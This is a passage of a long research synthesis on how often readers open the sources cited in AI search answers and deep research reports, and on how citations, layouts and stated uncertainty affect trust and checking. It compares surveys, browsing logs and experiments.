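If "often" means one visit in ten, which is already a loose use of the word, the survey answers imply a click rate of 4 per cent. That is close to the lower estimate from Agarwal and Sen's field experiment (about 3 clicks per 100 searches with an overview). To match Pew's 1 per cent, "often" would have to mean one visit in 40, which for Pew's average panelist is less than one click a month. The Reuters Institute, citing Pew's study, describes its survey results as broadly in line with web-tracking data, but this is true only if people use "often" very loosely.

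The comparison is rough because the institute surveyed six countries about AI search answers in general, while Pew tracked Google searches in the US. People who click a lot might also see fewer AI answers, which would lower the share of visits with a click, but the surveys give some reason to doubt this. Younger people say they click more, and Pew Research Center found that they are also far more likely to say they often see AI summaries. Giving more weight to people who see many summaries would then raise the percentages in the table and widen the gap.

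### Flattery, memory and checks without clicks

Converting figures for people into figures for visits therefore explains only part of the gap. People may also overstate their checking to look good, remember it badly, or check without clicking.

People do some checking without clicking on a cited source. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, some respondents wrote that they compare AI answers with other sources, especially on health or politics. If they click an ordinary search result to do this, a log doesn't record the click as opening a cited source. Of people who use chatbots for news, 33 per cent told the Reuters Institute that they ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This may feel like checking, but it only gives the user another AI answer and doesn't require them to read the source.

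These habits could explain why someone who says she verifies AI answers leaves little trace in a log. They don't explain the Reuters Institute's click figures well, because the institute asked specifically about clicking through to links. Someone who reads an excerpt next to the answer or runs a second search has no reason to report a click, unless she took the question to be about checking in general. The explanation could still apply to the workers' survey and to general claims to verify.

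People may report more clicks than they made because they want to look good or because they misremember, and the two causes are hard to tell apart. On the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the institute's Digital News Report, names both as limitations of its click figures.

Some evidence suggests that people struggle to remember or recognize AI answers, let alone their clicks on them. In the institute's 2025 survey, 19 per cent did not know whether they had seen an AI search answer in the past week. In France, 29 per cent said they had, although the institute believes that Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews there. Some of them had probably used another search engine, but others may have mistaken an ordinary result for an AI answer. Such mistakes are unlikely to come from a wish to look good, since seeing an AI answer does not make anyone look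 better. This makes poor memory a more plausible reason why people overstate their clicking, but it does not show how much of the overstatement memory accounts for.

The evidence on whether people give flattering answers about themselves is more indirect. Workers in the Melbourne and KPMG survey admitted to unflattering behavior, including presenting AI content as their own, so people don't always make themselves look good when asked about AI. But we can't infer from this how honestly they answer questions about clicking on sources.

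Asking people what they would do avoids relying on their memory. Press Gazette's *Google may buy publishers time* reports that the polling company Ipsos did this in a nationally representative UK study for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. For the kinds of search that matter most to publishers, 37 per cent said they would click on at least one news or media link if they saw Google's AI Mode, compared with 26 per cent for ChatGPT and 41 per cent for an ordinary Google search without an AI summary. People can be optimistic about their future behavior, so these answers may still overstate how often they would click. The answers are also easy to mistake for a record of habits. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes the same research under a subheading that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

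To tell whether people overstate their checking to look good or because they misremember, researchers would need survey answers and browsing logs from the same people. The Reuters Institute surveyed one group and Pew tracked another. Pew's panel would suit such a test because its members already answer surveys and share their browsing data. Pew could ask them how often they clicked a cited source last month and how often they did something that wouldn't impress anyone, such as opening a weather page. If they overstated both by about the same proportion, poor memory would be the more likely cause. If they were accurate about the weather page and overstated only their visits to sources, a wish to look good would be more likely.

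## What readers do with citations in chat answers and research reports

Readers of cited AI answers do not open most of the sources, even when a researcher has asked them to judge the answers or encouraged them to click. People using AI tools for their own work decide what to check mainly by comparing it with what they already know, so they often leave claims about unfamiliar subjects unchecked. Evidence is scarcest for long reports. A limited search of preprints found no study that records how people check a commercial deep research report, and the closest substitute is the log of an AI research assistant for academics.

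### Students judging nine assistants

Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge nine chat assistants' answers to questions such as why leaves change color in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The instructions did not mention references, so the students were free to use them or not. ChatGPT's references had the highest hover and click rates of the nine, at about 22 per cent and 12 per cent.

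The paper does not specify whether these are shares of answers or of references. If 12 per cent is a share of references, the students opened about 1.1 sources per answer, since ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer. If it is a share of answers, they opened a source for about one answer in eight. Either rate is far above the 1 per cent that Pew found in ordinary Google searches, as we might expect from people told to judge accuracy.

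The students were mostly satisfied, with average ratings above 4 out of 5 for most systems. They often agreed with answers without looking at the references, even on systems whose references were poor. Qwen's references, for example, scored 2.27 out of 4 for accuracy, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's. Ouyang and Narechania conclude that the students relied on whether an answer seemed plausible. That is probably true for some questions, but the study does not separate these from questions that a student could judge well enough from what they learned at school, such as why leaves change color.

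The study had only 12 participants, so its ranking of the systems means little. The number of references doesn't explain ChatGPT's lead, since Claude gave exactly ten references every time. The study also tested the versions available in July 2025, and their makers have since replaced the underlying models.

### Experts encouraged to click

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, observed more qualified readers. Their 21 participants had a PhD or were working towards one, and they brought technical questions from their own fields. In 90-minute video sessions, each participant put the same questions to Google and to one of three answer engines (AI search tools that reply in text with citations), with seven people using each engine. The researchers encouraged participants to explore the results in depth and click on links, so they probably clicked more often than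 they usually would.

| System | Sources displayed per answer | Sources hovered over | Sources opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.00 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Bing Copilot | 4.46 | 2.10 | 0.76 |
| YouChat | 3.57 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Google | not reported | 11.81 | 3.80 |

Participants therefore opened roughly 26 per cent of the sources that Perplexity displayed, 17 per cent of Copilot's and 30 per cent of YouChat's. The comparison with Google is less informative about checking, because people open Google's results to find an answer rather than to check one.

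Copilot shows the source when the reader points at a sentence. One participant thought this would help more people check. Copilot had the fewest clicks. Perhaps the preview made some clicks unnecessary, but with seven people per engine, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Venkit and colleagues also tested whether people check more when they disagree. They first asked participants for their views on debated subjects, such as whether zoos should exist. Participants then asked some questions that favored their own view ("Why should zoos exist?") and some that opposed it. They opened 0.48 sources on average after a question that favored their view and 1.72 after one that opposed it. For hovers, the averages were 1.08 and 2.95. (These figures come from the paper's table, because its running text mixes up some of the hovers and clicks.)

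People often phrase questions in line with what they already think, which makes errors harder to catch. In a separate automated test, the three engines gave one-sided answers to between 50 and 80 per cent of the debate questions. Someone who asks why zoos should exist will therefore often get an answer she agrees with. She is then less likely to open the sources, so she is less likely to catch a wrong claim that suits her than one that annoys her.

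When these experts opened sources, they easily found problems. All 21 complained that an engine had cited a source that did not support the statement, and 18 complained about claims with no citation. But 14 also said that checking sources made the engines more work to use. One participant described relying on the presence of a citation: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

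### Why researchers check some claims and not others

Instructions and encouragement make it hard to tell what people would do on their own. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, tried to avoid this problem by watching 16 academics (11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers) do tasks they had already planned to do with an AI tool. Most used ChatGPT. They worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, and learned only in the interview afterwards that the study was about verification. The researchers chose tasks that gave participants something to verify, including finding literature, summarizing papers and developing research ideas, and left out programming, translation and creative writing.

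All 16 participants used their own knowledge to judge whether a response was accurate. When a response conflicted with what they knew, they often checked it. One participant noticed that the tool had merged two items from a list in a paper and went back to the original. Others became suspicious when a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors or when the tool made a bold statement without a reference.

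Participants checked parts of summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. They were most likely to check the summaries in which they could already spot errors best. One researcher said that unfamiliar topics need more care, yet she accepted a method she had never heard of as useful without looking it up.

A successful check could also lead a reader to stop checking. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up the second quotation in a response and found that its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. The participant accepted it as correct and did not check the first quotation or the next two. Testing a sample of claims and trusting the rest is sensible if errors come in batches, but one quotation is a very small sample. The participant's behavior fits a result in *Citations and Trust in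 LLM Generated Responses* (2025), which found that people who trusted the answers less checked more citations.

Whether participants checked sources also depended on the purpose of the task. People looking for literature examined the suggested sources closely, but two of the three who wanted research ideas did not check where the ideas came from. Six participants said they would verify information later, when they put it into a paper or dataset. This saves effort, because much of what a researcher reads never ends up in a paper. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, especially among new researchers. The housing employee in the earlier example has no such later stage, because she just forwards the report.

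Six participants pointed out inaccuracies but accepted them without looking further. One saw that the tool had written GPT-4 where the paper was about GPT-4V, a different version of the model, and decided that it made no difference. That may have been reasonable for the task.

### How well the checks worked

The researchers in this study had several ways of checking, and most of them didn't test whether the source supported the claim.

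| What researchers did | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the tool for sources | Whether the tool can offer any | One person asked three times and got invented references and the same two links |
| Followed the link or looked for the reference in Google Scholar | Whether the source exists | Some links led to missing or different pages |
| Looked up the journal or author | Whether the source is reputable | The AI tools gave too little information, so people had to look elsewhere |
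| Opened the source and looked for the claim | Whether the source supports the claim | A word search can miss a passage that the tool has rephrased |
| Asked a second AI tool | Whether the two tools agree | Both tools can be wrong |

The most common strategy was to open the source and look for the claim, but this took effort. One participant copied "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT, searched for it in the paper, and found the passage only after deleting "theory". Others failed because they could not remember the tool's exact wording or because it differed from the paper's. A failed word search is therefore weak evidence that a claim is wrong, and a reader in a hurry may not try a second search.

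Checking could also lead someone to reject a good source. Consensus, an AI tool for finding research papers, wrongly labeled a paper as a systematic review. One participant opened the link, believed the label and discarded the paper because systematic reviews weren't useful for the task.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues do not count how often each strategy succeeded, and 16 people would be too few for reliable rates. They also point out that thinking aloud reveals deliberate decisions better than quick ones. A reader who finds a claim plausible and moves on may say nothing that can be recorded, so the study describes the checks people made more fully than the claims they never considered checking.

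### Reading long reports in Asta

A chat assistant's answer may have ten references, but the reader of a longer report also has to choose which parts to read. The best evidence on this comes from Asta, an AI research assistant run by the US-based Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed Asta's logs from February to August 2025. They released a dataset of 258,935 queries from users who had agreed to share their data. Some of these queries went to a tool that returns a list of papers, and the rest went to ScholarQA, which takes about two minutes to write a report with citations.

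These reports run from 1,500 to 4,000 words, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). One 1,500-word example had 35 citations to nine papers. To check all of it, a reader would have to open nine papers and make at least 35 comparisons. Some early reports also contained claims labeled "LLM memory", which Asta wrote without a relevant passage from a paper, so readers could see that there was no source to open.

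ScholarQA first shows each section as a title and a one-sentence summary. Readers must expand a section to see its citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper and a link to its page on Semantic Scholar, the institute's academic search engine. The log so records when readers expand a section, view the evidence for a claim and go on to the paper's page.

Users skipped the introduction 43 per cent of the time and expanded the second section most. They most often moved to the next section, but in 52.4 per cent of reports they jumped between sections at least once. Expansions fell with each section after the second, and the last section a user opened was typically between the second and the fifth. Fewer readers could therefore catch errors in the later sections. Anyone who read only the one-sentence summaries saw claims without the citations needed to check them.

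Users clicked on citations to see excerpts 27 per cent more often on their fourth query than on their first. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 10 clicks per 100 reports, for example, would rise to about 13. Haddad and colleagues attribute the increase to users discovering that they can verify claims by clicking.

The increase has other possible explanations. Part of it may come from less interested users dropping out, if the figure for first queries includes people who never came back. People's questions also changed. Broad exploration of a topic fell from 61 per cent of users' first queries to 53 per cent of those after their tenth, while requests for citations and evidence rose from 6 to 10 per cent. People who ask for evidence have a reason to click on it even if they do not doubt the report.

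Users rarely opened the cited papers. They clicked at least one paper link in 5.5 per cent of the reports that an AI model rated as high quality and in 3.8 per cent of those it rated as low quality. Low-quality reports presumably need more checking, yet users were less likely to click a paper link in them. This may be because better reports cite papers that people want to read.

The excerpt cards probably make some of these visits unnecessary, but Asta chooses the excerpts. An excerpt can match the claim even when a condition elsewhere in the paper changes the excerpt's meaning, and a reader who reads only the card won't see that condition.

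Time also limits how much people can check in one sitting. The median ScholarQA session lasted eight minutes, including about two minutes of waiting for each report. With one report, that leaves about six minutes, enough to read about 1,500 words at an ordinary pace, which is the length of the shortest reports. Half of ScholarQA's users returned to an earlier report, typically after several hours, but they may have done so to copy a paragraph as easily as to check sources.

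### Commercial deep research reports

Asta's reports are short by commercial standards. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compared 100 reports from each of several systems. Those from OpenAI and Qwen averaged about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens (about 3,800 to 5,300 words), and Gemini's averaged more than 9,000 tokens (nearly 7,000 words). The word counts are converted at a typical three-quarters of a word per token.

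Research on these reports has mostly examined the text, not what readers do with it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* used an AI model to judge quality. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) had people compare 20 reports from a new system with those of a text-only rival, but they rated reading experience and usefulness, and high ratings don't show that anyone opened a source. A limited search found no direct study of what readers do with the reports, but it did not cover journals or news reports, so one may exist. The companies that run these tools presumably have their own logs.

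Asta is the nearest substitute because people used it for real work and its reports are long and cited. Judging by how people used it, readers of commercial reports are likely to skip parts of them, and most are likely to follow few of the links. I would not apply Asta's percentages to commercial reports, because its users were looking for scientific literature and many probably knew how to read a paper. Its collapsed sections probably encouraged skipping, and its excerpt cards let readers check citations in a way other tools may not. Commercial reports can also cite news articles, company pages and government websites, which are often easier to read than scientific papers.

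The studies that observed readers have the opposite strengths. Venkit and colleagues could see what experts made of a source after opening it, but the answers were short and displayed about four sources each. If the housing employee opened one or two sources, like the average Perplexity user in that study, she would cover one or two thirds of a three-source answer but only 2 or 3 per cent of the sixty links in her report. She would have to open about 15 links to match the 26 per cent that those experts opened. People may become more careful when a report is long and important, but nobody in these studies was working with such a report under a deadline.

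In a direct test, researchers would give people a long report containing known errors and an ordinary reason to use it, such as preparing a budget. They would then log which sections people read, which links they opened and what they changed before sending the report on.

### What everyday users do in chats

Researchers have large collections of everyday users' conversations with chat assistants, but few records of clicks. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 AI answers and the user's next message after each, using one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of chats that people had agreed to share with researchers. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned the answer in 28.7 per cent of these cases, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?")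 or by disputing it.

The 28.7 per cent figure looks far higher than the click rates, but it leaves out people who read an answer and wrote nothing more. It comes to about 105,800 replies, or 22 per cent of all 489,283. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one further answer that got no reply, the share would fall to 18 per cent of answers. It would fall again if we included conversations with only one answer, which the study excluded.

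Asking "Are you sure?" is not checking a source. The logs also don't record what people did outside the chat, so some users who seemed to accept an answer may have looked it up, and some who disputed one may have just read the source.

Most of these users had little to open, since only 1.33 per cent of the answers contained a written web address. About 32 per cent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, although the software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small test. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. In the records from Perplexity, about 40 per cent of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source attached. Even so, many everyday users seem to see phrases such as "studies show" without a study to check.

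Users questioned answers more in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, they questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14 per cent) or information (12 per cent) than help with writing (5 per cent). Users often discover errors in technical advice because they try it and it fails, which doesn't happen with a wrong date in an essay.

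These figures depend on how a language model labeled the replies. One human reviewer agreed with 89 per cent of the model's "check" labels and 92 per cent of its "challenge" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true share could be higher.

### Comparing students, experts and everyday users

The studies don't show whether experts, students or everyday users check sources most carefully, because the groups had different tools, tasks and instructions. The experts in the answer engine study opened about one source per answer after researchers encouraged them to click. The students may have opened about as many on ChatGPT, or far fewer, depending on what their 12 per cent figure refers to. Everyday users' conversations often contained no links.

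Expertise probably helps readers notice errors more than it leads them to open sources. Experts asking about their own fields recognized citations that did not fit, and academics caught misreadings of papers they knew. But the same academics accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, and even people with doctorates opened few sources when an answer matched their opinions. Outside their own fields, experts may therefore check sources much as other readers do.

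Less specialized readers can benefit from sources too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people, whose experience with AI varied, use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources to verify details, and were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when the sources contained helpful information. But they had been assigned questions to answer correctly, and in the second half of the session the researchers suggested prompts such as asking for supporting sources.

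*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that much of the research uses general knowledge or fact-checking questions, whereas everyday users often ask about their own lives. This difference could make everyday users more or less likely to check sources than the people studied. Someone asking about her own medication has a stronger reason to check than a student judging an explanation of autumn leaves. But she may also have less of the knowledge needed to notice an error, and such knowledge most often prompted the academics to check.

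## How citations affect trust and the decision to check

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also make them think they don't need to. *When Should I Trust This?* quotes an AI user who said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Readers who see links this way may feel that the AI has already done the checking.

If citations have this effect, adding them could let more errors through. Suppose the housing employee gets a report without links and catches 20 per cent of its errors from her own knowledge or a second search. Once the AI system adds links, she catches 3 per cent of the errors by opening sources, but she is also less suspicious because of the links, so she catches only 15 per cent of the remaining errors in other ways. Her total catch rate falls from 20 to about 18 per cent (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.15 ≈ 0.18). These numbers are invented, and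 researchers have mostly measured trust rather than catch rates. But because people open so few sources, even a small loss of suspicion could outweigh the benefit of the links.

### Real and random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, reports an experiment on how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one citation or five. Some of the people who saw citations got valid ones, and others got random ones.

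The citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and participants had to point at a number to see the web address. Software produced the valid citations by searching Google for the finished answer and attaching the top results. GPT-4 had not used these pages to write the answer, so a "valid" citation was probably on the right topic but did not necessarily support the claim. The random citations came from other participants' questions.

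People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust too, but less than valid ones. (The comparison of none, one and five citations treated all of the roughly 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so its result is less certain than it looks.)

Random citations did worse than valid ones, which is odd because the two looked the same until someone pointed at them. Participants pointed at citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10 per cent), but 42 per cent of the people who saw citations did so at least once. Those who found an irrelevant address early may have trusted later answers less. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since fewer than 200 people saw citations.

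Random citations didn't seem to increase trust when people checked them. Answers whose random citations were checked averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that a bad citation persuades only readers who don't look at it, but the people who checked may already have doubted the answer.

### Whether distrust leads to checking

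Ding and colleagues based their study partly on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, who linked trust to not monitoring someone. If you trust a mechanic, you let him repair your car without watching. Applied to citations, the theory predicts that being able to check an answer makes people trust it more, but that checking it is a sign of distrust. The researchers also drew on social proof, the idea that people treat others' endorsement as a reason to believe something. A citation can look like an endorsement even if nobody opens it.

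As the theory predicts, participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The paper's abstract describes this as "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which sounds as if checking reduced trust. But the researchers did not control who checked, so there are at least three possible explanations:

- People checked because they distrusted the answer, as Baier's theory suggests.
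- People distrusted the answer because they checked. Those with random citations would have found an address that had nothing to do with their question.
- Something else caused both. An obscure question, for example, might make people less sure of the answer and also more curious about where it came from.

The researchers adjusted for whether the citations were random. This accounts for the average difference between people shown random citations and those shown valid ones, but not for the loss of trust when a particular person discovers a bad citation. Participants also rated each answer only once, after they could look at the citations, so the rating doesn't show what they thought beforehand.

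If distrust leads people to check, anything that makes an answer look more trustworthy will also make them check it less, but that doesn't follow if checking leads to distrust. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people to rate their trust in an answer before they see its citations, then telling a randomly chosen half to open them. The first rating would show whether people with doubts check more, and comparing the halves would show how checking affects trust. Checking might well increase trust if the citations were good.

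The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey and the study by Ding and colleagues can both be right because they measured different behavior. The survey asked about clicking through to a source, and people who trusted AI search answers reported doing this more, which seems to contradict the theory. Ding and colleagues recorded people pointing at a citation number to see the source's address.

### Bad links and wrong answers

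In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read nine answers that the researchers had collected from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text was the same for everyone, but only one group saw the links to sources. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

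On a seven-point scale, links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points, which are very small effects. They are probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments, an effect at least this large appeared about 3 per cent of the time for trust and 4 per cent for sharing.

According to the abstract, links increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". To test this, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the answers, replacing one link in each with a bad one, which was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the group with links saw the bad version of some answers and the good version of others. A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance. People clicked more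 and spent longest on the first answer they saw, but Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed a bad link even there.

This test is narrower than the abstract suggests. Only one link in the answer was broken and the text did not change, so people who trusted the answer were not necessarily trusting a wrong one. They also couldn't tell that the link was broken without clicking it. The result is good evidence that readers tend to miss a single broken link, but it doesn't show that they would trust an answer with only fake sources as much as one with real sources.

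The two remaining answers are more informative about wrong answers, because Google had made mistakes in both. Its answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Its answer about vaccines gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the cited article did. Li and Aral excluded both answers from the test of bad links, but they measured how much links affected trust in each. Links significantly raised trust in the wrong answer about inflation, but not in the wrong answer about vaccines or in five of the seven other answers. One case is not much evidence, but the inflation answer shows how a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing even when opening the cited article would expose the mistake.

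Li and Aral found that participants who trusted an answer more also clicked slightly more, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people who check trust less. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including the clicks needed to give the ratings. People who saw links made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who saw the plain AI answer, but people who saw a line of user feedback instead of links made 0.43 fewer than the plain-answer group, so we can't infer from differences of this size how many people opened a source. The links did make people spend about six seconds longer per answer, but mostly on the first three answers, so any interest the links aroused seems to have faded quickly.

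Other experiments also suggest that seeing a source has a modest effect. *When Should I Trust This?* showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Some of the screenshots had source icons under the answer. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. On average, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Source icons did not reliably change these ratings. Participants could not open sources from a screenshot, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing the icons.

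The effect may depend on the type of question. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared several ways of explaining an AI answer and found that naming its sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective. This doesn't explain all of Li and Aral's results, since links raised trust in an answer about police oversight but not in one about vaccine schedules. But if the pattern holds more generally, links would be most persuasive for claims like the grant limit, where a wrong figure can do the most damage and can be checked against a source.

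### How the layout affects clicks and hovers

The way an AI system presents its citations has a large effect on how often people open them. He and Liu tested four layouts for *Seeing to Think?* by having 372 people write a short essay with an AI assistant on universal healthcare, social media regulation or gene editing. Participants had to send the assistant at least four messages and cite at least four different sources. Every layout offered the title, website and an excerpt for each source:

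- The collapsible list hid these details until the reader clicked.
- The hover card showed them when the reader pointed at a citation.
- The footer listed them at the end of each answer.
- The sidebar showed them next to the sentence that cited them.

The table gives averages per person. The hovers include both the citations in the text and the cards with the details.

| Layout | Hovers | Times a source was opened | Total reading time |
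|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 24 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 23 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 36 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 41 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The assistant displayed about 26 citations per person, so people with the collapsible list opened at most one in six, and people with the hover card about one in twenty. The hover card probably reduced the need to click because it already showed an excerpt. This comparison is much stronger evidence that previews replace some clicks than the low click rate of the seven experts who used Copilot in Venkit and colleagues' study, because about 90 people were randomly assigned to each layout.

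Many participants cited sources they had never opened. People with the hover card had to cite at least four sources but opened only 1.2 on average, so they left an average of at least 2.8 cited sources unopened. They may have read the excerpts, which can be enough for a simple claim, but they could also have cited a source because its title looked suitable.

Hovering over a source is weak evidence that a participant checked it, although He and Liu describe the hover card as allowing "on-demand verification". Participants had to point at a source to drag it into their essay as a citation. The cards in the footer and sidebar were also always visible, so participants could easily pass the cursor over one on the way to something else.

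The layout had no significant effect on trust, confidence or how transparent people found the system. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can make sources more prominent without losing users' trust. This is plausible, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none. Because every layout had citations, the experiment also can't show whether including citations raises trust.

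The number of sources people open seems to be a poor measure of their distrust. People with the hover card opened about a quarter as many sources as people with the collapsible list, yet the two groups reported similar trust. Someone may open few sources because they trust the answer or because the layout gives them less reason to click.

### Stated uncertainty

Showing readers where an answer is uncertain might counter any carelessness that citations cause. One group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers with colored highlighting and learned that green marked text for which Google had found similar content elsewhere, while orange marked text for which it had found conflicting content or none. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colors.

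People who saw the highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw none. The highlighted answers had no links, so participants could not have opened the sources from the page, and they may have given up on answers that looked unreliable. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows that a warning can reduce trust without making people read more carefully.

A statement of confidence can lead a reader to think they don't need to check an answer. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took high confidence to mean that the AI had already "double-checked" it. Others thought a percentage described how likely the answer was to be right, or how much of it was accurate. In the experiment, people rated answers with a high-confidence message as slightly more accurate than answers with a low-confidence one (3.77 compared with 3.62 out of 5). The difference was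 similar for right and wrong answers.

A small pilot suggests that expressing uncertainty in AI answers can prompt readers to check the sources. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people quiz questions with AI answers, some of which began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70 per cent of the uncertain answers and 30 per cent of the others. After opening a source, they accepted 58 per cent of answers when the source matched the answer and 16 per cent when it was unrelated.

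Six people are too few to treat this as more than a hypothesis to test. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that people accepted nearly all of the unchecked answers with unrelated sources but only about 62 per cent of those with matching sources, even though nobody could tell the two apart without opening the source.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the benefit depends on whether the AI is uncertain about the claims that are wrong. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and the AI marks 20 claims as uncertain. If the reader checks 70 per cent of the marked claims and 30 per cent of the rest, as in the pilot, that makes 38 checks.

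| Wrong claims marked as uncertain | Wrong claims the reader checks |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2 of 10 (as if marked at random) | 3.8 |
| 0 of 10 | 3.0 |

The reader does the same amount of work in all three cases. If the AI rates its mistakes as high-confidence, its warnings direct her to claims that are right, and she would find more errors by choosing claims to check at random.

### When it is reasonable to trust a citation

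Some trust in citations is reasonable. Hardly anyone checks every footnote in a textbook, and people would learn very little if they did. If claims with citations are right more often than claims without them, readers should trust the cited claims more, even without opening the sources. In that case, the higher trust in the experiments need not be a mistake.

Some evidence shows that citations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than making them trust every answer more. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations open a window showing the steps behind a claim. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people with citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. Kim and colleagues found that sources made people rely more on right answers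 and less on wrong ones. But this requires sources that readers can use, and Kim and colleagues presume that junk or broken links would not have helped.

A reader who never opens a source can't tell how reliable the citations are. The experiments with random and broken links suggest that people respond to the presence of a citation even when the citation is bad. Readers who don't check might be right to trust a model today, but if the AI company's next model cited sources less accurately, they would probably trust it about as much as before. Other people check textbooks and Wikipedia articles, but the housing employee and her manager may be the only people who ever read her report.

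A reader could instead base her trust on occasional checks. If she picked 20 citations at random over a few months and all of them supported their claims, that would be encouraging but limited evidence. Even if 14 per cent of the citations were bad, she would have about a 5 per cent chance of picking 20 good ones (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). She would also have to start again when the company changed the model.

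A reader can have good reason to trust each citation in a report and still expect a mistake somewhere. If each of sixty citations has a 95 per cent chance of supporting its claim, she should expect three that don't. If errors are independent, the chance that all sixty support their claims is less than 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Even at 99 per cent per citation, it is only about 55 per cent. If one of the claims is a grant limit that her manager will use to set a budget, she has more reason to open its source, even though it is no more likely to be wrong than the other claims.

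## How long it takes to check a cited report

Checking every cited claim in a deep research report would probably take a reader several hours. The housing employee's AI system wrote her heat pump report in twenty minutes. Checking sixty cited claims would take her four hours at four minutes per claim, roughly the pace of people in a 2026 study. The timings come from related tasks, such as checking statistics in an article, and range from half a minute to 25 minutes per claim.

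### How many claims there are to check

A report usually contains more cited claims than sources. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems for surveys of academic research and used a language model to count the statements in them. They collected these reports in July 2025, and both companies have since changed their systems, so today's counts may differ. The table gives averages per report.

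| | OpenAI Deep Research | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements | 88.2 | 96.2 |
| Statements without a citation | 38.9 | 49.6 |
| Sources | 9.9 | 32.4 |
| Cited statements per source | 8.9 | 3.0 |

Ordinary language models with a search tool averaged only about 7 to 16 cited statements on the same task, though Li and colleagues limited them to five searches or page visits.

Asta, a research assistant for academics, cited an average of 22.2 papers per report in one round of tests and 27.3 in another, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*. In the first round, the number ranged from 8 to 42 depending on the question.

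A reader checking all the cited statements in an average OpenAI report would open about ten sources and make 88 comparisons. Each of the 39 uncited statements would take longer to check, because she would have to find a source herself.

### Where the time goes

The time it takes to check one claim has five parts:

time per claim = find + open + locate + judge + (r × resolve)

Here r is the share of checks that leave the reader in doubt. The first four parts usually take seconds or minutes, but resolving a doubt can take much longer.

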